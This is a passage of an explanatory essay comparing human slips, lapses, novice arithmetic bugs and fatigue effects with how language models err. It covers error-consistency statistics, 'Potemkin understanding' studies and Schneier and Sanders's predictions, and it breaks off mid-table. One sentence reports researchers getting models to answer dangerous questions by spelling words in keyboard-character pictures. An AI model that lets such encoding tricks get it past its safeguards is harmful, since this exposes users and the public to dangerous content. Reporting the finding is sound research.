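# Do language models make mistakes the way novices and tired people do?

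## Human slips, novice mistakes and fatigue, and how models produce answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Language models now write software, draft documents and work through long tasks with little supervision, and somebody usually has to check the result. People often check this work the way they would check another person's. They look hardest at the difficult step, where a beginner would stumble, and at the last pages, where a tired colleague would have stopped paying attention. Whether these habits suit a language model depends on whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people, in the same places and for the same reasons, and whether those mistakes change over time in the same way.

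Psychologists classify human errors by how the result came to differ from what the person intended. A slip is a wrong action by someone who intended the right one, such as pressing the wrong key. A lapse is a failure of memory or attention that makes someone skip a step or lose track of the goal. A mistake is an action that goes as intended but follows from a wrong plan, rule or belief. James Reason, a British psychologist, set out this division in his book *Human Error* (1990) and gave hospital examples in a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake, as has a junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need an adjustment.

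### Slips and lapses

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection, and tried to work out what kind of mechanism would fail in these ways. His explanation is based on schemas, organised units of know-how that can each run a piece of behaviour. An intention activates a parent schema, which activates child schemas for the parts of the job. Each child schema runs when the situation matches its trigger conditions well enough, and a very active schema needs only a rough match. A skilled person therefore has to specify little more than the top-level intention, and the rest runs mostly automatically except at a few critical choice points.

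Errors can enter at three stages of this process. First, a person can misread the situation while forming the intention, like a typist who enters text when the editor is in command mode. Second, the wrong schema can become active, or the right one can fade, as in Norman's example of somebody standing at an open refrigerator with no idea why, which Reason would call a lapse. Third, the right schemas can run at the wrong moment, which is how speakers swap the first sounds of two words.

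The best-known type is the capture error, in which a familiar routine takes over from the less familiar action that the person intended. Norman's example is a trip to the fish shop. The route there is almost the same as his route home from the university, which he drives far more often. His intention to buy fish activates the home route plus one extra schema, for turning off at a particular junction. On the way he talks to a passenger or thinks about something else, and the turn-off schema loses activation. When he reaches the junction, where the road matches the conditions for both routes, that schema is too weak to run. The habitual one runs instead, and he arrives home without any fish.

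The driver knew where the shop was the whole time and could have told any passenger who asked, so his mistake didn't come from ignorance. He drove competently, but toward the wrong place. Another informant, who had been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to jack, queen, king.

Slips are most common in practised routines because only a practised routine can run without attention. A learner who thinks about every step has no strong habit that could take over. Reason calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". He estimates that about 40 percent of absent-minded slips are strong habit intrusions, his name for capture errors. Norman had cautioned that collections of everyday slips cannot yield frequencies, since people choose what to write down, so the figure is best read as meaning that these intrusions are common. It is better established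 that they need a familiar setting, attention elsewhere at the choice point, and a change in the goal or surroundings that makes the usual action wrong.

In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The bus hit a low railway bridge, which tore off the top deck, and six people died. Reason uses the crash to show how disastrous a strong habit intrusion can be, though the error was as ordinary as driving straight home when you meant to stop for fish. Elsewhere in the chapter, using Chernobyl as his example, he argues that the harm an error does depends largely on the circumstances, not on what went on in the person's head.

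Paying attention at the wrong time can also cause slips. Someone who returns to a routine after an interruption may misjudge how far they had got. They skip a step if they overestimate their progress and repeat one if they underestimate it.

Reason built his scheme on the work of Jens Rasmussen. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), Rasmussen had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels of control over behaviour. At the skill level, smooth automatic patterns run without conscious control after a person states an intention. At the rule level, the person is in a familiar situation and picks a stored procedure, learned from experience or instructions, that they can usually state. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so the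 person has to set an explicit goal, think about how the system works and try out plans, mentally or in practice. Slips and lapses belong to the skill level, and mistakes to the other two.

The levels overlap, since the same task moves from the knowledge level toward the skill level as a person trains. People are also slow to return to the knowledge level, so even experts make mistakes. Rasmussen quotes operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who told Congress after the 1979 accident that they had been trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

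People catch many of their own slips, often within a second. Norman argued that this requires a monitor that compares the intention with the act, with both described at the same level. One driver meant to ask a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window". He repeated the request several times, increasingly frustrated, because he was checking his pronunciation rather than his choice of word. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no action to check. In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, Sellen (1994) collected nearly 600 slips and mistakes in a diary study to classify how people detect their errors. The diaries could not include errors that people never noticed.

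### Novice mistakes

A child who has not learned to borrow may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. For 52 − 37, the child works out 7 − 2 = 5 in the units column and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens column, and writes 25 instead of 15. The same child correctly writes 21 for 58 − 37, because no column needs borrowing.

Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, called such a wrong rule a bug, by analogy with a computer program that does what its programmer wrote but not what they intended. They represented a skill as a network of small procedures, replaced each with faulty versions and had a computer work out the answers. For 15300 − 9522, which is 5778, the smaller-from-larger bug gives 14222. A child who writes 0 in every column where the top digit is too small gets 10000. The wrong answer is therefore evidence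 of which rule the child followed. Brown and VanLehn (1980) wrote in *Repair Theory* that saying a child has a bug means predicting both which problems the child will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers.

Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils follow procedures very well but often have the wrong one, whereas teachers tended to assume that pupils know the procedure and follow it erratically. One boy's teacher thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. In fact, whenever a column added up to more than nine, he wrote down the carried digit and left out the units digit. On a word problem that called for 2975 + 1828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3191. The teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he couldn't do word problems either. The same bug appeared in his multiplication.

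The rule behind a pupil's wrong answers is hard to work out. Brown and colleagues built a game, BUGGY, in which teachers diagnose a simulated pupil by setting it problems. One team saw the pupil answer 17 + 5 with 13 and decided that it was adding the carried 1 to the units column instead of the tens. They tried two similar problems and confidently announced that they had found the rule. Their rule gives 51 for 21 + 39, but the pupil answered 15. The pupil's answers all fit a cruder rule, which is to add up every digit. Both rules gave the same answers on the team's test problems because those problems were so similar to the first example.

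Brown and VanLehn then asked where bugs come from, and why children have some but not others that are just as easy to imagine. They proposed that a child with an incomplete procedure follows it until he or she gets stuck, which they called an impasse, and then improvises a repair. Without the rule for borrowing, a child reaches an impasse in any column where the top digit is smaller than the bottom one. Stopping there is one known bug. Swapping the two digits produces another, smaller-from-larger, and writing zero produces a third. Leaving the space empty and moving on would be another repair, but the theory rules it out with a filter against blanks inside an answer. The theory also generates some bugs that the researchers had never seen in a child, such as adding in the columns where borrowing is needed. They admitted that the part of the theory that produces the incomplete procedures was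 inadequate.

The theory explains only some of children's errors. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, modelled more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds and accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that were not wrong number facts. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that diagnostic programs of this kind failed on about half of the children. Children also switch between bugs. VanLehn, in a passage quoted on the reference page *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, called this bug migration and explained it by a stable gap in the procedure that the child patches differently on different days. So novices' mistakes are systematic in where they occur and somewhat less so in the wrong digits they produce, and a fair share of children's errors remain unexplained.

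Beginners also see problems differently from experts before they start to solve them. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems on cards by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper. Both groups made about the same number of piles (8.4 and 8.6 on average), but the doctoral students took longer, 45 seconds per problem against 30. The undergraduates put "blocks on inclined planes" in one pile and things that rotate in another. The doctoral students made piles for conservation of energy and for Newton's second law, which grouped problems that look nothing alike.

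For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the relevant law separately. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems by their objects, but also made a pile called "conservation of energy" out of two problems that mention energy but whose solution requires momentum. Somebody who picks a method from a problem's wording will look competent until the wording suggests the wrong law.

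The result became a standard picture of expertise, but it is less secure than its fame suggests. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer) reports that attempts to repeat it frequently fail, because the contrast depends heavily on the choice of problems. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh) found a much wider spread of expertise in large university classes than eight undergraduates could show. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre) found that surface similarity misled experts too, and that novices could use principles some of the time. The tendency is probably real, but a single sorting test is a poor way to decide whether somebody is a novice.

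For *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025), a physics teacher asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from that year, to sort 60 of his old exam questions using Chi's instruction. The model grouped them by topics that matter for the solution rather than by surface features such as cars or graphs. Its groups were also narrower than a general "energy conservation" category, so they count as valid under the coding rules of Chi's method. The test covered only one batch from one model, and the original cards were not available for comparison.

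### Fatigue

A fatigue effect is a decline in performance that comes with time on task or lack of sleep and that rest reverses. Reason holds that tiredness makes errors more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of them. For instance, an inspector who is tired or in a hurry is more likely to miss an obvious defect.

The classic experiment on vigilance came out of the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully watch a screen. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth sat people alone in front of a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour it jumped a double step, and the person had to press a key. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26 percent in the second and about 28 percent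 in the last, so most of the decline came within the first hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial level.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed six decades of work on it in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). In typical laboratory tasks the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. When the signals are hard to see, it can start within five minutes.

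Their title reflects one side of a long dispute. On the resource view, watching for rare signals is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can replenish it. The evidence is that people rate these tasks as hard work and come out of them stressed, that performance drops faster when the task is more demanding, and that blood flow to the brain falls along with detection. On the underload view, people make mistakes because the task demands too little of them. In *"Oops!"* (1997), Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues had people press a key for every digit except 3. The work is easy and dull, so people drift into pressing automatically, speed up, and then press the key for the 3 as well. This is something like a capture error in which the experiment has trained the habit.

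The dispute is still open, and each side has findings that the other struggles to explain. Making the task harder often worsens performance, which is difficult to explain if monotony is the only cause. But a simple loss of attention doesn't easily explain why detection recovered for a while when Mackworth telephoned people partway through and asked them to do better. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed a compromise in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They suggested that the supply of attention stays constant but the control that keeps it on the task weakens, so more and more of it goes to daydreaming.

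Julian Lim and David Dinges pooled 70 articles with 147 cognitive tests in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (2010). They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between sleep-deprived and rested performance in units of the spread between individuals. The largest effect was on missed or very late responses in simple attention tests (g = −0.78). The effect on accuracy in reasoning tests was −0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. A night without sleep therefore impairs watching for a light much more than solving a puzzle, at least when the puzzle is short and interesting. This suggests that a tired colleague's work needs the most checking where the task was monotonous.

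### The human patterns side by side

The table describes typical cases. A tired expert can produce the first, second and fourth rows in a single afternoon.

| Kind | Usual location | Usual form | Time course | Does the person notice? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Practised routines, at the point where the intended action departs from the habit | A competent piece of some other, more familiar action | Scattered; likelier with distraction or after a change of plan | Often, and quickly, if the result looks wrong | Attention at the choice point; controls and objects that look different; immediate feedback |
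| Lapse | Between forming an intention and acting on it; after interruptions | A missing or repeated step, or a lost goal | Likelier the longer the intention has to wait | Often late or never, since nothing visible marks an omission | Checklists, reminders, fewer interruptions |
| Novice mistake | Items that need the rule or idea the learner lacks | The answer that a specific wrong rule produces | Present from the first such item until somebody corrects it, though the wrong rule may vary | Rarely; the answer looks right to its author | Teaching aimed at the particular wrong rule |
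| Fatigue effect | Long, monotonous stretches with rare signals | Missed signals and slow responses, plus more slips and lapses | Steep in the first half-hour or so, then flatter; worse with hours awake | Unreliably; a missed signal gives no warning | Rest, sleep, shorter watches, feedback on performance |

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words or parts of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually many billions of numbers. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, adjusting the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it on examples of good answers and on tasks whose results a program can check, which makes useful replies more likely.

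To answer a question, the model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

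The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Once the software has drawn a wrong token, that token is part of the input for every later one. The model can write a correction after it but cannot remove it.

The draw itself is called sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous it is. With a score zᵢ for token i, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

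At a low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and at a high temperature the other tokens get a larger share. Suppose a model gives "15" a probability of 0.94 as the answer to 52 − 37 and "25" a probability of 0.04. If someone asks it a hundred times, it will answer 25 about four times. These errors look like a child's bug that comes and goes, or like a moment of inattention, but the model was in the same condition all hundred times.

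The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the user's material and whatever the model has already written. A document outside the window has no effect on the answer unless the software fetches it, even if the user has mentioned it elsewhere. The weights hold what the model learned in training, but any information about the current task has to be in the window.

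Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For 52 − 37, it might write that 12 − 7 is 5 and that 4 − 3 is 1, and then give 15. These steps are ordinary tokens, and they work as scratch paper because later tokens can depend on them. An error in a step can therefore carry over into the answer.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The model writes a request, for example to open a file or run a program. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. If the text outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or summarise the older parts, and the model loses any detail the summary leaves out unless it looks that detail up again.

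A model's weights do not change while it produces an answer, and earlier work does not deplete anything in the model. Given the same text and settings, it computes the same probabilities on the thousandth step as on the first, apart from tiny rounding differences. If an agent's work gets worse as a task goes on, the cause must be in the context, the task or the surrounding software. The context may have grown long, or filled up with irrelevant material and earlier errors. The later steps may be harder, or depend on more of what came before. The software may have cut out something important, or a tool may have started to fail. An hour's pause, which would help a tired person, does not remove any of these causes.

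## What would count as a resemblance

The claim that language models make mistakes like people can be true in one sense and false in another, because errors can resemble each other in location (which items or steps go wrong), form (what the wrong answer looks like), time course (how the chance of error changes as the work goes on) or cause. Two solvers can match in any one of these and in little else. For example, an agent whose work gets worse over a long task resembles a tired person in time course, even though rest won't help it.

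### Agreeing on one thing only

Suppose a pupil and a program each do twenty subtractions, and both get only the six that require borrowing wrong. They make errors on the same problems, but the pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, while the program's answers are off by one or two with no visible pattern. A lesson on borrowing ends the pupil's errors within a week but has no effect on the program's.

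Two bookkeepers can make errors of the same form for different reasons, each writing 4,360 for 4,630. One makes the error because he is tired, so it happens late in the day and in long columns. The other types 4,360 from habit because it is one supplier's usual charge, so she makes the error at any hour but only with that supplier.

A proofreader and a program could show the same time course for different reasons, each missing 2 percent of the errors in the first fifty pages of a manuscript and 6 percent in the last fifty. The proofreader misses doubled words and recovers after a night's sleep. The program misses changes in the spelling of names because the early chapters no longer fit in its context window, so a night's break would not help.

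A shared cause can also produce errors with nothing else in common. Of two clerks who make capture errors, one writes last year's date on forms, mostly in early January, and the other puts files where they belonged before the office moved its cabinets, mostly when the phone rings.

Cause is the hardest of the four to establish, because two solvers' mistakes can match in location and form but have different causes. A pupil who forgets to carry writes 85 for 36 + 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes research on the internal computations of Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to that research, Claude works out this sum along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the answer is about 92. The other works out only that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. If the estimate were 88 instead, the nearest number ending in 5 would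 be 85. The model would then give the pupil's wrong answer without having forgotten to carry, since it wasn't carrying. Asking Claude wouldn't reveal the cause either, because it describes the schoolbook method when asked how it got 95.

If a language model makes errors in the same places people do, it makes sense for someone checking its output to look there, whatever the cause. But without a shared cause, there is little reason to expect the resemblance to hold for a new model or a new kind of task.

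### Measuring agreement

Counting the questions that two solvers both get wrong is a poor measure of shared error location, because two good solvers agree on most questions simply by being right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this problem in research on vision, where they wanted to know whether image-recognition networks find the same pictures hard as people do. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters, and called the result error consistency:

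κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both solvers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the agreement to expect by chance is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two solvers have accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 percent, so chance agreement is 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 percent, then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23. On a 100-question test, they would both be right on 75 questions and both wrong on 5, compared with 2 expected by chance. A κ of 1 means they always fail together, 0 means their failures overlap no more than chance predicts, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different questions.

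These two solvers could never reach a κ of 1. The weaker one makes 20 errors and the stronger one 10, so even if all 10 fall on questions that the weaker one also misses, the two solvers still disagree on the other 10. Observed agreement can't exceed 0.90, which caps κ at 0.62. In general, the highest possible observed agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies.

This cap matters more as models improve. If people score 80 percent on a test and a model scores 99 percent, κ can't exceed about 0.08, even if the model's errors all fall on questions that people miss. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that κ is 0 when exactly one solver is perfect and undefined when both are. A low κ between people and a much better model is therefore weak evidence that different questions are hard for each. A fair comparison needs a test on which both make a reasonable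 number of errors.

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate visual system, it was 0.711. The two networks tended to get the same pictures wrong, and these differed from the ones people got wrong. Later vision models agree more with people, with κ between 0.15 and 0.45 in *LAION-C* (2025).

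Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Two sorting programs, for example, can use quite different algorithms and produce the same list every time. They also advise showing the pictures to each person in a different random order, because people make more errors towards the end of a session. With a fixed order, those errors would fall on the same pictures and make them seem harder than they are. Randomizing the order deliberately removes the effect of time from a measurement of which pictures people get wrong, so a study of fatigue needs a different design.

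Error consistency also ignores which wrong answer a solver gives. A network that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books can have the same κ with a person. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that takes the wrong answer into account. It is called misclassification agreement, and it applies Cohen's kappa only to the items that both solvers got wrong. The paper compares this to an exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding or have both misread an ambiguous question. Suppose two students miss the same 20 four-option questions and pick the same wrong option on 12 of them, or 60%. If the three wrong options are equally tempting, they would agree on a third by chance, so the score is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.40.

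*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to distorted pictures, and the results differed. On mildly distorted pictures, several models came close to the level of misclassification agreement that people have with each other, but their error consistency with people stayed below the level between people. So when a model and a person both failed on a picture, they often made the same wrong guess, but they failed on different pictures more often than two people do. Models' scores have to be compared with the scores between people, because on pictures so distorted that people could only guess, people hardly agreed with each other, and no model could have agreed with them.

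### Why models might err like people, and why they might not

Language models learn from what people wrote, including what people got wrong. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times in confident prose, and a model that predicts text well must be able to predict it. Slips are rarer in print because writers and editors correct most of them, and a finished page doesn't show that its author was exhausted. Training on human text is therefore a decent reason to expect human mistakes, a weaker reason to expect human slips, and hardly any reason to expect fatigue.

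Another argument for expecting a resemblance is that any learner, human or not, tends to settle on the easiest rule that gets most of the practice examples right. In subtraction, taking the smaller digit from the larger works in every column that needs no borrowing, so a child or a network that had seen only such columns would have no reason to drop the rule. But learners that favour easy rules may still settle on different ones. In an experiment that Queloz and Beckmann cite, researchers trained GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but it relied partly on the actors' names, and changing a name often reversed its classification. It's hard to imagine a person who can read the review making that mistake.

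People and models do seem to share some behaviour. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), replacing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. Both could solve one version of a problem and fail another that seemed to need the same knowledge. It is easy to mistake this inconsistency for a peculiarity of machines, especially if nobody has given people the same problems.

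The case against resemblance starts with differences in how people and models get and keep information. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven such differences. In one, people take in a situation through their senses and concepts, while software mechanically splits a model's text into tokens. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that current models have no body, don't go on learning from experience and lack a stable internal state. A person corrected by a colleague on Monday usually remembers the correction on Tuesday, whereas a model can use it then only if it is in the context. Novices gradually improve and tired people decline, and both patterns require a solver that changes as it works.

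The training goal differs too. The first stage of training penalizes a model equally for probability it gives to an absurd next token and probability it gives to a near miss. People suffer far more for a ridiculous error in front of colleagues than for a subtle one. This could be one reason models sometimes make errors that no competent adult would.

We can't predict from any of these arguments how large the differences in behaviour will be. Different mechanisms can produce the same errors, as with the sum that came to 85. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an error people wouldn't make doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability in question. That inference holds only if an ability is either fully present in its human form or entirely absent.

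### Schneier and Sanders's predictions

The best-known statement that models err differently from people is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. They start from the safeguards that people have built against their own errors. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and surgical teams count the instruments before they close the patient. These safeguards work because we know roughly when and where people fail. Schneier and Sanders argue that models fail in stranger ways, and that a model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

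The essay contains no measurements, but its claims translate into predictions that somebody could test.

| | People | Models | What would count against the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Errors cluster at the edge of what the person knows | Errors are scattered across topics | Models fail mainly on questions that people also find hard |
| Admitted ignorance | Someone who makes errors on a topic often also admits not knowing it | Wrong answers come with as much confidence as right ones | Models express less confidence in the answers that turn out wrong |
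| Time course | Errors rise with tiredness and distraction | Models don't tire | Models' errors rise over long work in the way that people's do |

The claim about location is more useful if it means that a model's errors follow what people find hard less closely than another person's errors do. Taken literally, it means that what people find hard is unrelated to where a model fails, which is easy to refute and probably stronger than Schneier and Sanders need.

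Errors that look scattered to a person can also follow a pattern. Queloz and Beckmann discuss TaxiGPT, a small model that researchers trained on the turns of Manhattan taxi rides. The turns it gave were nearly always legal, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced the taxi away from its destination on three quarters of its turns. A passenger would have found the errors bizarre, but they clustered on rides unlike those in training.

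Schneier and Sanders concede several parallels. Small changes in a prompt can change a model's answer, just as the wording of an opinion poll changes people's answers. Some models, like people, remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. But researchers also got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling words as pictures made of keyboard characters, which wouldn't fool a human.

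One of their recommendations depends on the prediction about scatter. Since a model doesn't get bored, they suggest asking it the same question several times in different wording and combining the answers. This helps if the errors vary between attempts. But a model with a fixed wrong rule, like a child with a subtraction bug, will give the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement will look reassuring. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It reports a link between how consistently a model applies a concept and how prone it is to repeating a dangerous clinical error when the same situation is reworded. The link held when comparing models, so it may help in choosing a model but not in judging a particular answer.

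### Potemkin understanding

Exams for people rely on people misunderstanding things in only a few ways. A child who borrows correctly and one who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will both get 58 − 37 right, but only the first will get 52 − 37 right. An examiner who knows the common misunderstandings therefore needs only a few well-chosen problems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such exams are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

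Their formal argument starts with X, the set of every piece of text relevant to a concept, such as all the poems that might or might not be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each item in X as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. This set is small because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S agrees with it everywhere, so a person who answers every question in S correctly has understood the concept.

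Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If F_l = F_h, the keystone works for models too. If F_l contains any other interpretation, a model may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and each question that such a model gets wrong is a potemkin. The condition F_l = F_h is stricter than it needs to be. Models could misunderstand haiku in ways that no person ever has, and an exam written to catch human errors would still be valid for them if its questions also caught those misunderstandings.

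Mancoridis and colleagues measured how common potemkins are in two ways. In the first, they took 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined by judging whether examples fitted, producing examples under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rates were 0.55 for judging and 0.40 each for producing and editing.

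In the study's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ends in "out", it ends the third line with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answers that they don't.

The second procedure is automatic and has two parts. In one, a model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges it in a separate conversation. The researchers call the rate of self-contradiction incoherence. It was 0.22 overall, ranging from 0.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. In the other part, a model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes five related questions, answers them and grades its answers, including some it has made slightly wrong on purpose. Disagreement between the grade and the intended result gave a rate of 0.62, which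 the researchers regard as a lower bound because a model can also miss its own errors.

Where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 means no better than chance. The 0.55 for judging examples corresponds to about 28 percent wrong answers, the incoherence of 0.22 to 11 percent and the lower bound of 0.62 to 31 percent. In *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But the critic also halves the 40 percent failure rates for producing and editing, which the researchers hadn't doubled.

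Its other, more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so a definition is a poor keystone even for people. The physics student who put momentum problems in a pile called "conservation of energy" could probably have recited the law. Mancoridis and colleagues tried stricter keystones, which also required several correct judgements, but later performance improved only modestly. They also give examples of failures that, in their view, no human who understood the concept would make. They didn't give the tasks to people, though, so the human failure rate is unknown. The automatic procedure also lacks a human comparison, and a person who had to write, answer and grade five questions about second cousins would get some of them wrong too.

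The rhyming example also looks more human than Mancoridis and colleagues allow when they call its combination of right and wrong answers irreconcilable with anything a human would give. Someone who makes a slip, like Norman's driver on the way to the fish shop, also knows what to do, does something else, and recognises the error when someone points it out. The error rate does seem unlike a person's, because people don't usually slip four times in ten on a short task that they understand and have time for.

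Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "Potemkin" because it implies a facade with nothing behind it, whereas the model could explain the rule and spot the violation. Its behaviour can't show whether the machinery for applying the rule was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden by another part of the network. For example, the researchers who tested TaxiGPT concluded from its errors that it was far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map inside it and traced the errors to the part that tracks the taxi's location.

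Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the 2025 study's idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 400 puzzles from a well-known reasoning test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The usual task is to apply the rule to a new grid. They added five more: write the rule as a program, judge whether new pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result. The models solved between 63 and 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual form, but passed all five additional tasks on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote themselves, no model managed more than 8 percent.

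Much of this drop comes from having to pass five tests in a row. To separate that effect from a real gap between knowing a rule and using it, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5 percent of trials with five different tasks, and in 20.2 percent with one task repeated five times. So most of the failures would have appeared even if the task had stayed the same. Without the task of inventing a pair, the two rates were nearly equal, at 15.0 and 14.4 percent.

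The models were also inconsistent from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. The formula for error consistency gives a κ of about 0.59 between the two runs, so a person is unlikely to agree with the model much more closely than that.

When a model had written a correct program for the rule but got another task wrong, the wrong answer matched its own program only 21 percent of the time. A correct program should rarely match a wrong answer, which partly explains the low figure. Still, the figure suggests that the model made most of these errors without faithfully following a wrong rule, unlike a child with a subtraction bug.

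*PotARCin* replaces poems and game theory with grid puzzles, so it can't show whether the 2025 rates have fallen. It also ran most models at low reasoning effort, and it too lacks a proper human comparison. Team members checked that the new puzzles were solvable, but no group of ordinary people did the five tasks.

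## Do models and people fail on the same questions?

People who check the hardest parts of a model's work first assume that it makes mistakes where a person would. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models that are now outdated. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to the GPT-4 of 2023; ten were LLaMA models from Meta; and twelve came from the open BLOOM project. None was a reasoning model or could use tools.

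The models answered questions from five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers looked for a measure that tracks how hard people find the questions.

| Benchmark | Task | What makes a question harder | Example, with its human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | More carrying | 24,427 + 7,120: 35 |
| Anagrams | Turn 3 to 20 jumbled letters into a word | More letters | "efe": 18 |
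| Cities | Name the largest city within some distance of another | A less well-known city | Within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
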